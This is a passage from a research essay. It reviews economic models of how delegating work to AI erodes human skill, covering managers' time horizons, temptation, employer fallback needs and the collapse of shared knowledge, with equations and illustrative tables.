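*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a companion paper, does include checking. Workers decide whether to delegate a task and how much effort to spend looking for errors, and they redo the task if they find one. In the paper's main example, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and the AI succeeds at 65%, so delegating without checking would lower the success rate. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors, the rate rises to 78%. Catching about 38% is enough to match the worker's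 unaided rate.

Because checking takes effort, a very small difference in how good people are at it can change whether their best choice is to work by hand, delegate with checks, or delegate without them. Some workers who are unbiased and right about the AI still sensibly check less than their employer would like, because they lose less from a mistake than the employer does. But Huang and colleagues model a single task, so nobody's ability to check declines. A model that combined the two papers, with checking that both depends on skill and maintains it, could show whether good judgement about individual answers lasts.

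### Learning from the AI's work

The basic model also assumes that people learn nothing from the tasks they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi relax this assumption by letting the AI's output move a person's skill towards the AI's own level. With full delegation, skill settles at βθₐ/(β + Δ), where β (beta) is how strongly people learn from the AI. If people learn from the AI as fast as they forget (β = Δ), they end up with half the AI's skill. With an AI skill of 0.8, a newcomer who started at 0.2 and an expert who started at 0.9 could both end up at 0.4.

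This could help explain why customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI assistant broke down. It also means that people who would never have become very good on their own may be better off in the low-skill steady state, while those who would have become experts lose the most.

The second equation doesn't apply to tournament games, because players can't delegate moves in them. The improvement among Go professionals therefore doesn't contradict the model.

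### How firm the two steady states are

In other models too, skill falls as AI assistance increases. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people put in less effort when they have more assistance, and the whole distribution of skill in the population settles at a lower level. This result doesn't depend on a sharp boundary, but it follows fairly directly from the assumption that assistance and effort are perfect substitutes.

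A model in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) does have a sharp boundary, with a tool's availability representing the AI's skill. When the tool becomes available often enough, people who can work without it suddenly lose that ability, and making the tool a little scarcer again doesn't bring it back. Someone who never learned the skill ends up dependent on the tool once availability passes 38% of its maximum, while a well-trained person can still work without it until about 87%.

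Krakauer also grades the evidence for each part of the model, and rates the evidence that unused skills decay as strong. A meta-analysis with 189 data points from 53 studies found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. But that is the loss when people stop using a skill completely, and most AI users still do some of the work. Krakauer rates the support for two stable states as moderate and indirect, because it comes from observations of pilots who rely on automation, and nobody has varied a tool's availability to see whether the same people get stuck in one state.

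In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) fit a very similar pair of equations to real data. In their simulations, people's skill collapses when the AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance. By their measure, which is based on exams and coding tests, GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023. No general collapse has followed, but the model doesn't predict when one would happen, so its absence is only weak evidence against the model.

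The model's fits to data are also weak evidence for it. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate that reproduces the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate. One adjustable number can always match one observation, whether or not the model is right. Their test on school mathematics scores in 15 countries is more serious, but it uses internet adoption in place of delegation, and the scores end in 2022, before or just after ChatGPT was released.

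The models also differ on recovery. In Park and colleagues' model, a person who has lost almost all of a skill can barely relearn it, even if the AI is taken away. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone whose skill has fallen to 0.1 gets back to 0.4 after about 2.3 units of time without AI. People in that model stay at low skill because at every moment the AI does better work than they would, so they have no reason to stop using it. This is a much milder kind of irreversibility, and an employer or a school could end it by requiring practice.

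### If AI outperforms every human

Huang and Vishnoi conclude that AI use can lower both skill and long-run performance. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually reaches the best possible performance. If so, a person who keeps practising will eventually outperform any imperfect AI.

Even with this assumption, the loss of performance shrinks as AI improves. A person with no skill who delegates everything fails 25% of the time when the AI's skill is 0.5 and 4% of the time when it is 0.8. Better AI therefore draws more people into the low-skill region, but being there lowers their performance less.

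If the AI is better than any human can become, the loss of performance disappears. Suppose that practice can raise people's skill to at most 0.9 and the AI's skill is 0.95. Delegating everything then gives the best results at every point in time, so nobody ever has a reason to delegate less, and the high-skill steady state no longer exists.

Preserving human skill doesn't necessarily improve results either. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people working with an AI and found that the pair never outperformed whichever of the two was better alone, even when people's skill didn't decay. The pair did so only when the model included an added term that let human skill improve the joint output. If people have nothing to add to a superior AI's work, we need a reason other than better results to preserve their skill.

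One such reason is that the AI's advantage may not last. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people tend to copy peers who are doing well. Experts switch to AI only if it earns more than expert work, after accounting for quality and price. An expert's unaided work is worth 1. Lambiotte gave the AI a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, by raising its value from 0.6 to 1.2 and later returning it to 0.6.

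After a short period, people went back to working alone. After a period of about 16 units of time or more (16 weeks, if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week), most kept using the AI even though it was again worth much less than an expert's work. By then they had lost the skill that would have made working alone worthwhile. Those who tried it did badly at first, and few others copied them.

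In Lambiotte's basic model, whether a population can recover from full dependence depends on how quickly people relearn the skill. The speed at which they lost it doesn't affect recovery, but it does affect how easily they become dependent in the first place. For someone using a superhuman AI, this suggests asking how long it would take to become competent again if the AI got worse or more expensive. Losing the skill is a small risk if relearning it takes a week, but someone who would need ten years has to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

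Krakauer also questions the assumption of perfect human performance, by making the highest skill a person can reach depend on the tool. A map shows its users how places relate to each other, so they can learn to manage without it, whereas satellite navigation gives instructions and hides the reasoning. If people can work out too little of how a tool works, even experts lose their skill by using it. This limit on skill seems too strict, since people can also learn from teachers, books and practice. But it suggests that an AI that shows a method people can follow may leave them more skilled than an equally accurate one that gives only the answer.

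### Slower adjustment and other remedies

If people lose skill because they adjust their delegation to performance, they could adjust it more slowly. This works for the person in the first table. With an adaptation rate of 0.3 instead of 3, that person ends up fully skilled, because they overtake the AI while still delegating little more than 30% of tasks.

But slower adjustment protects only people who are less skilled than the AI. An expert with a skill of 0.8 who keeps delegating half of their work to an AI with a skill of 0.5 ends up with a skill of 0.33, so they need to cut back before their skill drops below the AI's. They do so in time at an adaptation rate of 3, but not at 0.3. A rule that made everyone change their habits slowly would help many trainees but harm some of their supervisors.

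Huang and Vishnoi propose a different measure for people in the expert's position, which is to react more strongly when they outperform the AI than when it outperforms them. They then reduce their reliance faster, and the high-skill region grows. People who combined the two measures would be slow to increase their reliance on AI and quick to reduce it. This is a deliberate bias towards distrust, so it conflicts with calibration in the same way as underrating the AI does.

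They also analyse a penalty for delegating, in which a teacher detects some of the AI-generated work and marks it more harshly. If the teacher detects half of it, an AI with a skill of 0.5 becomes only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.39. The person in the first table, whose skill is 0.4, would immediately start delegating less. The penalty changes people's behaviour without requiring them to believe anything false about the AI. But it relies on detection, and it treats a student who learned from the AI's answer the same as one who copied it.

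Schools and employers could also delay access to the most capable AI until people have some skill, or require practice. In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the standard scenario. The benefit depends on how fast skill decays. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, someone who delegates the other 80% ends up with a skill of 0.11 if the decay rate is 2, and 0.56 if it is 0.2. To set a sensible practice requirement for a profession, someone would first have to measure how fast its skills fade when people delegate part of their work.

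### Testing the model

Huang and Vishnoi explain how researchers could estimate the decay rate, the adaptation rate and the AI's skill from records of repeated work. For each period, the records would need to include the share of tasks each person delegated, how well they did the rest alone, and how well the AI did comparable tasks. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have illustrated the method only with invented data.

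In that illustration, a person's skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over four periods while their delegation rises from 20% to 38%. The estimated decay rate is 2.4, and the saddle point is at a delegation level of just under 10%. The person is therefore in the low-skill region from the first period. At that point they still do 80% of the work themselves, and they could learn of the coming decline only from a forecast.

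People choose which tasks to delegate, so their performance on the ones they keep is a poor measure of their skill. Someone who does only the easy cases alone will look more skilled than they are. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend giving people randomly chosen tasks without AI. Di Santi and Florida propose similar "AI-off" assessments at regular intervals, and would treat falling scores as a sign of harm even when results with the AI are improving. These tests are also practice, so frequent testing would reduce the loss of skill it measures.

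The model would be in doubt if early delegation didn't affect later skill among people who started out equally skilled, if the estimated boundary didn't predict people's eventual skill levels, or if a better AI didn't lower the boundary. To test the effect of a better AI on the boundary, researchers could randomly give similar trainees a stronger or a weaker AI.

None of these results would fully establish two steady states, because a gradual decline could produce some of the same patterns. Krakauer suggests a more direct test, in which researchers make a tool more available to a group and later return it to its original availability. If the group's unaided skill recovers fully, a single steady state is enough to explain the loss. If it stays low, people can get stuck at a lower level of skill. Researchers would have to wait long enough for people to relearn the skill, or slow recovery would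 look like permanent loss.

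## Whose time horizon decides how much AI is used

The people in Huang and Vishnoi's model compare only today's results. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) instead models a decision-maker with perfect foresight, who knows exactly how much skill a worker will lose by using AI and often chooses heavy use anyway. How much AI is used depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks, and at work the decision-maker is often a manager.

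### Output, skill and the discount rate

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker's output at any moment is

*y* = (1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*

*S* is the worker's skill, and *u* is how intensively they use AI, from 0 to 1. The first term is what the worker still produces unaided, and the second is what AI use adds. Part of that addition, α, is the same for everyone, and another part, β*S*, grows with the worker's skill. The last part, γ*u*, represents diminishing returns, since people use AI first where it helps most.

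Skill changes according to

d*S*/d*t* = κ[(1 − *u*)*S̄* − *S*]

*S̄* is the worker's potential, the skill they would reach without AI. Someone who keeps AI use at 0.25 drifts towards three quarters of their potential. The learning rate κ (kappa) sets how fast they approach that level and how fast they recover if they stop using AI. At a rate of 0.3 a year, they cover half the distance in about 2.3 years.

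The decision-maker adds up all future output but gives less weight to later years, according to a discount rate δ (delta). The decision horizon is roughly 1/δ. At a rate of 0.1, the horizon is ten years, and output ten years away counts for 37% of its value. At 0.3, the horizon is a little over three years, and the same output counts for 5%.

The mathematics is simplest when β is 1, so that AI adds the same amount whatever the worker's skill. Caosun and Aral call this the skill-neutral case. The best level of use is then constant:

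*u* = [α − κ*S̄*/(κ + δ)] / 2γ

Here α is the immediate gain from the first bit of AI use, and κ*S̄*/(κ + δ) is the later output lost as a result, after discounting. A less patient decision-maker has a higher δ, which makes this discounted loss smaller, so they choose more AI.

The table shows the results for a fully skilled worker with a learning rate of 0.3 and *S̄*, γ and α all equal to 1. Without AI, this worker's output would stay at 1.

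| Discount rate of whoever decides | AI use | Output at first | Years until output drops below 1 | Skill in the steady state | Output in the steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 6.9 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 3.2 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Only the present counts | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

### A loss people choose

Suppose the worker, whose discount rate is 0.1, decides how much AI to use. They get almost seven years of higher output and then a permanent loss of about 2%. At that discount rate, the whole path is worth 1.6% more than a career without AI. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. The worker makes no error about the AI or about their own future, so better calibration would not change the choice.

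Whether the worker chooses well depends on whether they would defend that discount rate, which the model takes as given. At a rate of 0.1, output twenty years from now counts for only 14% of its value, and the worker's older self, who lives with the lower skill, has no say in the choice.

With a discount rate of 0.1, the worker in the example loses output in the long run only if AI quality, α, is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range the worker doesn't use AI, and above it long-run output rises. At an α of 1.5, AI use rises to 0.375 and output settles about 5% higher than without AI, but unaided skill settles 38% lower. A better AI can therefore remove the loss of output while deepening the loss of skill. In that case, the worker has reason to regret using AI only if they want to be able to work without it.

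### The augmentation trap

A manager may instead decide how much AI workers use, by setting targets they can meet only with AI or by building AI into the workflow. Caosun and Aral define the augmentation trap as a case where the worker ends up worse off over their lifetime than they would have been without AI, judged by the worker's own discount rate and including any value they place on their skill.

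In the example, a worker with a discount rate of 0.1 exactly breaks even under a manager with a rate of 0.3. If the manager's rate is any higher, the manager chooses more than double the AI use the worker would choose, and the worker is in the trap. The worker loses about 5% of the value of a career without AI if the manager's rate is 1, and 12.5% if the manager counts only the present.

Workers can use too much AI and still be better off than if they had never had it. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay three years with a worker planning a ten-year career, in a case where AI helps skilled people more. Under the manager's choice, AI use is 0.26 and the worker's skill settles at about 0.75, compared with 0.14 and 0.86 under the worker's own choice. By the model's equations, the worker is still slightly better off under the manager's choice than without AI.

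A patient manager can also put workers in the trap by ignoring what their skill is worth outside the job. People use their skills to change employers, work on side projects, or understand things for themselves. If the manager and worker in the skill-neutral example both have a discount rate of 0.1, the worker is in the trap once a unit of skill is worth more to them outside the job than a sixth of what it adds to output. When the outside value is a sixth of what the skill adds to output, the worker would have chosen half as much AI use as the manager does. When it is a third, the worker would have chosen none.

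These figures count everything the worker produces as the worker's gain. Many employers would keep most of the early rise in output, which would make the trap begin sooner.

Caosun and Aral have no data on which jobs are in the trap, and some of their examples fit the evidence poorly. They list experienced doctors using diagnostic AI among the cases that turn out well, but the Polish colonoscopy doctors found fewer adenomas when working without AI than they had before it was introduced. Scripted customer service is among their harmful cases, although support agents who had used AI did better during outages than before they got it. The model also assumes that using AI always reduces skill, so it doesn't cover people who learn from the AI's output, as Caosun and Aral acknowledge.

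### Why experts can thrive while novices lose everything

When AI helps novices much more than experts, the same tool can have opposite effects on the two groups. In the model, this happens only if β is well below 1 and returns diminish slowly. Novices then get caught in the same loop as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, while experts gain little or nothing from AI, so they keep practising and reach their full potential.

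In Caosun and Aral's example, workers can reach a skill of 5 but learn slowly, at a rate of 0.1 (with α = 2.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 1). An expert with a skill of 5 would produce less with AI than without it from the first day. According to Caosun and Aral, workers who start below a skill of about 1.67 end up with no skill, while those who start above it reach 5.

Caosun and Aral give the discount rate in this example as 0.1, but 1.67 is the threshold for someone who gives future skill no weight at all. (Catrinescu (2026) notes in *The Capability Transfer* that they have revised their paper since this April 2026 version.) The next table uses the same equations to compare two policies for a complete beginner by total future output, discounted at the decision-maker's rate.

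| Decision-maker | Learn without AI | Hand everything to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year horizon (rate 0.1) | 25 | 15 |
| Three-year horizon (rate 0.33) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

A beginner who plans ten years ahead does better to learn the skill, while a manager who plans three years ahead does better to have the beginner delegate everything to AI. The beginner's future skill therefore depends entirely on who decides. This supports Caosun and Aral's more general claim that a modest difference in time horizon can determine whether a worker near the threshold becomes an expert or loses the skill completely.

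A long horizon gives beginners a reason to learn without AI only while the AI is weak enough. If α rises to 4, a beginner with a ten-year horizon gets 30 from delegating everything and 25 from learning without AI. An expert with the same horizon should still work unaided, because that yields 50, compared with 37.5 for full delegation.

### Temptation

Caosun and Aral conclude that workers who choose their own AI use never fall into the trap, because they could always choose none. This assumes that turning down an option takes no effort. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) instead assume that resisting a quick reward does take effort. In that case, an AI can make people worse off even if they decide not to use it.

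In the model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate payoff and a long project with a larger, later one. AI raises an unskilled researcher's chance of success, but researchers build skill only by working without it. The model also includes a self-control cost, which grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the one the researcher chooses.

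Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds half the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. A successful short project yields 1 now, and a successful long one yields the equivalent of 2 later. If the self-control cost is 1.2 times the squared gap, the options have these values.

| Option | Value if AI doesn't exist | Value if AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Long project, alone | 0.70 | 0.23 |
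| Short project, with AI | n/a | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | n/a | 0.83 |

Without AI, the researcher takes the long project. Once AI is available, doing the long project without it means giving up a tempting 0.80 now, which makes the project much harder to stick to. A patient researcher still avoids AI to become skilled, since a skilled researcher can earn 1 every period, but they now learn on the short project. If they value each period at 90% of the one before, the availability of AI lowers the average value of their career from 0.97 to 0.94, even though they never use it. Fudenberg and Levine call this switch from the long project to the short one "reversal".

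If the researcher values each period at less than about 72% of the one before, and the long project is still worth the equivalent of 2, they hand the long project to the AI and stay unskilled. Fudenberg and Levine call this "blowing off." When the self-control cost is somewhat higher, an impatient researcher gives up the long project altogether and does the short one with AI, which Fudenberg and Levine call "discouragement."

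AI can also lead people to learn more and still leave them worse off, so more learning doesn't prove that AI has helped. In this model, a skilled researcher can always get a quick payoff of 1 and has to resist that temptation to do anything longer. Suppose the long project pays 4 and the self-control cost is 3.7 times the squared gap. Without AI, the researcher prefers to remain unskilled, which is worth 1.08 per period, compared with 1 for being skilled. With AI, an unskilled researcher faces temptation too, and the value of remaining unskilled falls to 0.83. The patient researcher therefore becomes skilled but ends up with 0.92, less than the 1.08 available before AI.

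Nobody has measured these self-control costs for AI, and some of the results depend on their exact form. If the cost grew in proportion to the gap instead of its square, reversal could not happen. Fudenberg and Levine also assume that a skilled person does better working alone than with AI, which is already untrue of some tasks. Their more general point rests on fewer assumptions. If resisting AI takes effort, people who want to learn may reasonably prefer not to have it for a while. They suggest training rules and staged access, in which people get the AI only after building some skill.

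### Employers who need people to step in

An employer has its own reason to preserve its employees' skills if the AI sometimes fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm whose AI outperforms its employees whenever it works. Over two periods, the firm decides how much of the work to route through each employee. Involving employees lowers output now but leaves them better able to take over from the AI later.

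The firm preserves only as much skill as it needs. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the AI starts with a capability of 0.5 and the firm wants its workers at a skill of about 0.25. It fully involves workers who start below about 0.22, because they improve most and their wages are lowest. It doesn't involve workers above about 0.29, and lets their skill decline. Workers matter only when the AI is down, so this policy changes if the AI becomes more reliable and needs a fallback less often, but not if it becomes more capable.

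More reliable AI also makes it harder for workers to keep their skills. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn partly by taking over when the AI fails. With the learning and forgetting rates in their example, workers must stay involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 98% if it fails 1% of the time. At that low failure rate, the firm has almost no reason to pay for their involvement.

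Firms' incentives change when workers can leave. Singh and colleagues suppose that competing firms pay the same standard wage for a given skill, so a firm attracts people partly by offering work that builds skill. Firms then benefit from involving workers who are just below the AI's level, because involving them loses little output and extra skill raises their future wages most. Firms may therefore shift their investment from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. In this setting, firms offer more involvement when the AI is more capable.

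But being able to change jobs helps only if workers choose jobs for the skills they build. If skill-building has little effect on their choice, firms invest less in workers' skills in the first period than a firm whose workers can't leave, because people take their skills with them. Beginners, who need practice most, may lose in either case because they are the least attractive recruits.

### Does AI use shorten people's horizons?

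In these models, people's patience is fixed. If using AI made people less patient, it would make them want more AI, and even workers who control their own use could gradually use it more. There is very little direct evidence on whether AI use reduces patience, and no study appears to have measured people's patience before and after months of use.

In the closest experiments, reported in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that delays felt longer when people dealt with an AI agent instead of a human one. Petrova (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*. In one, people imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from either a chatbot or a human specialist. They could then take a $30 rebate immediately or $35 in four weeks. Those who had waited for the chatbot were more likely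 to take the $30.

Li and colleagues attribute this to people associating AI with speed, which makes any wait seem longer. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the AI took extra time to analyse the data, when the AI answered immediately, or when the delay was given as a calendar date. These results suggest a temporary distortion in how long a wait feels, but the experiments didn't test whether it lasts beyond the session.

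Some of the resulting choices were also not short-sighted. People who dealt with an AI chose car loans with higher monthly payments over a shorter period, which usually saves interest. Real borrowers on LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loan offers, also took shorter loans than the industry average, but its users may differ from other borrowers in many ways.

Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, asked 420 regular AI users, mostly students in Bogotá, to choose between using AI for one to four weeks and receiving money, either now or in three months. Students who scored higher on a scale of AI dependence did not value continued access more. The choices were hypothetical, and a single survey can't show whether AI had changed anyone's patience. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* proposes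 that the effect could also run the other way, with people who prefer instant rewards becoming more dependent on AI.

The fall in persistence that Liu and colleagues found may suggest that people who expect instant answers stop working toward slower ones. But people can give up on a fraction problem without caring less about their lives in ten years. Liu and colleagues also describe current AI systems as "short-sighted collaborators", which answer at once where a human mentor might hold back to let someone learn.

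That description shifts the focus to the AI developer's time horizon. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train models on users' short-term preferences will often reward answers that save effort. Those preferences may reveal little about whether the answers strengthen or weaken people's abilities over time. An AI could therefore favour short-term benefits even if its users are as patient as before.

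### Longer evaluation periods

If managers use too much AI because they look only three years ahead, companies could judge them over a longer period. Caosun and Aral propose tying managers' bonuses or promotions to how their workers' skills develop over several years. They compare this with shares that employees receive only after staying for some time, and with clawbacks, which let a company reclaim a bonus. In the skill-neutral example, lowering the manager's discount rate from 0.3 to 0.1 halves AI use.

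Bonuses might have to be deferred for a very long time to affect how much AI managers use. Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff and a manager who looks three years ahead. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of experienced people. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Those dates depend on assumed rates of AI adoption and progress, but the delay is plausible wherever experts take a decade to train, and deferring a bonus for three years would not help there.

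Even a patient employer is indifferent to skills that workers use elsewhere. A manager with the same time horizon as the worker can still put the worker in the trap, as the skill-neutral example showed.

Companies could test the proposal before adopting it widely. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly assigning some managers to short-term bonuses and others to targets covering several years. If they are right, managers with short-term bonuses should use more AI and their workers should lose more skill, but only in jobs where the long-run gain from AI is doubtful.

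### Regular unaided assessment

A company must measure skill to reward managers for preserving it, and output is a poor measure of skill. Under the manager who considers only the present, the worker's output after one year is 12% higher than without AI, but their unaided skill is already 13% lower. Regular tests without AI would reveal the decline more than a year before output drops below its old level. Caosun and Aral also suggest asking workers to explain their reasoning, to see whether they understand the work they hand in.

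Tests alone would not be enough to escape the trap, however, because the decision-maker in the model already knows how much skill the worker is losing and goes ahead anyway. Test results can change behaviour only if they affect somebody's pay, promotion or access to AI. A falling score is also not always a reason to act, since a good enough AI can leave a less skilled worker better off, at least if the worker places little value on the skill itself.

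Training that helps people learn faster would reduce both AI use and the loss of output. In the skill-neutral example with a discount rate of 0.1, raising the learning rate from 0.3 to 1 cuts the best level of AI use from 0.125 to about 0.05, and output settles only 0.2% below its original level. Because skill then returns faster, even an impatient manager has more reason to preserve it.

### Giving workers a say

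In Caosun and Aral's model, workers who set their own AI use avoid the trap. Giving workers that control seems like the most direct remedy, but it works only if their choices reflect their own time horizon. If promotion depends on this quarter's output, an ambitious worker will choose the same heavy use that an impatient manager would impose. Employers would have to change how they judge workers, for instance by promoting junior staff for demonstrated competence instead of the volume of their output.

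Workers would also have to know what they gain. The speedup illusion suggests they often don't. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the effort AI saves on simple tasks and use it more often than people predict. Fudenberg and Levine's researcher has accurate beliefs but would still benefit from a rule that made the AI unavailable during training.

Having a say in which tasks go to AI may matter more to workers than having a say in how much AI is used overall. MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) advises starting with bottlenecks that both workers and employers want to get rid of, since workers resist when AI takes over the parts of a job they enjoy. In a simulation from *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a low-skilled worker does best by delegating repetitive tasks and doing instructive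 ones alone, even though using AI earns more on both at first. This result depends on skilled people being able to solve novel problems that AI can't, which becomes less likely as AI improves.

The design of the work also matters. Caosun and Aral recommend designing tasks so that the result depends on the worker's judgement, such as having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before seeing the AI's version. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* suggests making AI slightly less convenient to use, so that people put in more effort. Most of these measures reduce output at first, so an employer with a short horizon is unlikely to choose them unless workers have some power to insist.

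Some workers have more of that power than others. An experienced engineer in a city with many employers can threaten to leave a job that erodes their skill, but an engineer in a town with one employer can't, and a beginner has little to bargain with anywhere. Beginners probably need rules that apply before they get full access to AI. Singh and colleagues mention some that institutions already use. For example, some set a minimum number of cases to handle without AI, and the energy company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before turning to AI.

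## How sensible individual reliance can drain shared knowledge

In most models of skill loss, the loss falls on the AI user or their employer. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a loss that falls on other people. Someone who works out a problem often leaves behind something others can learn from, such as a published case report or an answer on a forum. If they ask an AI instead, they may lose nothing themselves, but other people have less to learn from.

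Acemoglu and colleagues divide the knowledge behind a decision into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how bonds work or what causes a disease, is useful to many people. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk an investor can bear or which symptoms a patient has, concerns a single case. People usually learn both through the same effort. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that would help many other programmers, but gains little from writing it up.

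When one person's learning also benefits others, economists call that benefit an externality. People ignore it when they decide how much effort to put into learning, so even without AI they learn less than would be best for everyone. The AI in the basic model gives advice about the user's own case and adds nothing to general knowledge. It replaces the learning people do for their own benefit, so others no longer benefit from that learning either.

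### The model in equations

In each period, a new cohort of people makes decisions. Each person estimates one quantity about the world in general and one about their own case, and succeeds if both estimates are close enough to the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge as precision, the inverse of an estimate's variance. A function *G* converts precision into the chance of being close enough, so that a precision of 1 gives 68% and a precision of 4 gives 95%. In the simplest version,

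chance of success = *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*)

*X* is the precision of the general knowledge that a community shares. *Y* is the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case, which has three sources:

*Y* = *s* + *ae* + τ

Here *s* is what the person knows at the start, *ae* is what they learn through effort *e*, and τ (tau) is the precision of the AI's advice. How much effort they make depends on *R*, what a little more effort would be worth to them:

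*e* = *R*^ε, where *R* = *a* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*)

The function *g* is the slope of *G*. It falls as *Y* rises, because someone who already understands their own case gains little from studying it further. Better AI advice therefore reduces effort. A loss of general knowledge also reduces effort, because people need that knowledge to use what they learn about their own case. The elasticity ε (epsilon) determines how strongly effort responds. When ε is 5, a 10% fall in *R* cuts effort by about 41%.

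The last equation gives the general knowledge that the next cohort inherits:

1/*X*ₙₑₓₜ = *D* + 1/(*X* + *bNe*)

*N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *b* is how much each unit of effort adds. *D* is how fast knowledge goes out of date as new diseases or financial products appear, so a community has to keep learning just to maintain its level of knowledge.

These people know exactly how accurate the AI is and combine its advice with their own information in the best possible proportions. Nobody overrelies, and no confidence display could improve their decisions. If they underrated the AI, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, they would preserve more general knowledge, but each of them would do worse.

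### When shared knowledge collapses

Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the model's parameters, so the numbers in the next table are only illustrative. They come from the equations above with an elasticity of 5, *s* = 0.5, *a* = 2, *D* = 1/9 and, for the small community, *bN* = 100. The first column shows the chance that someone who has the AI's advice but makes no effort gets their own case right.

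| Right about own case, with advice and no effort | Success, first cohort with AI, small community | Long-run success, small community | Long-run success, community ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 61% | 63% | 62% | 64% |
| 68% | 68% | 63% | 69% |
| 74% | 73% | 48% | 72% |
| 78% | 77% | 0% | 73% |
| 81% | 80% | 0% | 62% |
| 84% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

In the row for 78%, the first cohort in the small community does far better with AI than without, because it inherits all the general knowledge of earlier cohorts. But that cohort does little to renew the knowledge. The second cohort succeeds 74% of the time and the fifth 64%, and from about the eighth cohort on, people do worse than if nobody had ever had AI. The advice about their own cases is as accurate as before, but they no longer have enough general knowledge to use it.

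Such a collapse happens from any starting point only if effort is highly elastic, with an elasticity above 4, and the AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold. In the example, the threshold is about 74% for the small community and 82% for the larger one. When effort is this elastic but the AI's accuracy is below the threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all.

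The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the effort people make when that knowledge is scarce. If general knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain what is left falls to 25% of its earlier level. With an elasticity of 5, actual effort falls to 18%, so knowledge continues to shrink. With an elasticity of 2, it falls only to 50%, and knowledge recovers. The figure also depends on how closely the two kinds of learning are linked. If contributions to general knowledge grew only with the square root of effort, collapse would require an elasticity above 8.

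Nobody has measured this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to differ between occupations, because licensing rules, liability and reputation also give doctors and engineers reasons to learn. They see little danger where effort responds weakly, and they are right about the trap. But in the model, general knowledge declines as AI improves at any elasticity, and it approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

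The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to it. Some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats that other programmers can't read, though an AI developer may train later models on them. The study also measured activity on only one site, and it doesn't show that programmers know less.

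Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the elasticity more accurately by comparing teams that get an AI assistant at different times and counting their public contributions. Researchers would need to separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, since those who stop matter more for a collapse.

### Whether people would return to learning

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when a community has less general knowledge, people can make less use of learning about their own case. Under this assumption, a scarcity of general knowledge gives people less reason to learn for themselves, so it doesn't push them back to learning as one might expect.

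*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion using Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. In Rogers' model, people can either spend resources to find out what is currently true or copy someone else without spending any. Copying spreads until it leaves people no better off than finding out for themselves. Le applies this to people who can ask an AI trained on what other people write. If a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out uses 0.2 worth of resources, people switch to the AI until it is right only 80% of the time. Some people then keep learning, so knowledge doesn't vanish, but on average people are no better off than they would be without the AI.

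Which of these is more realistic probably depends on the field. A programmer whose AI gives outdated advice about a library can test the code and read the documentation, so looking for the right answer is still worth the effort. A patient with an unusual disease can't replace missing medical research by studying their own symptoms.

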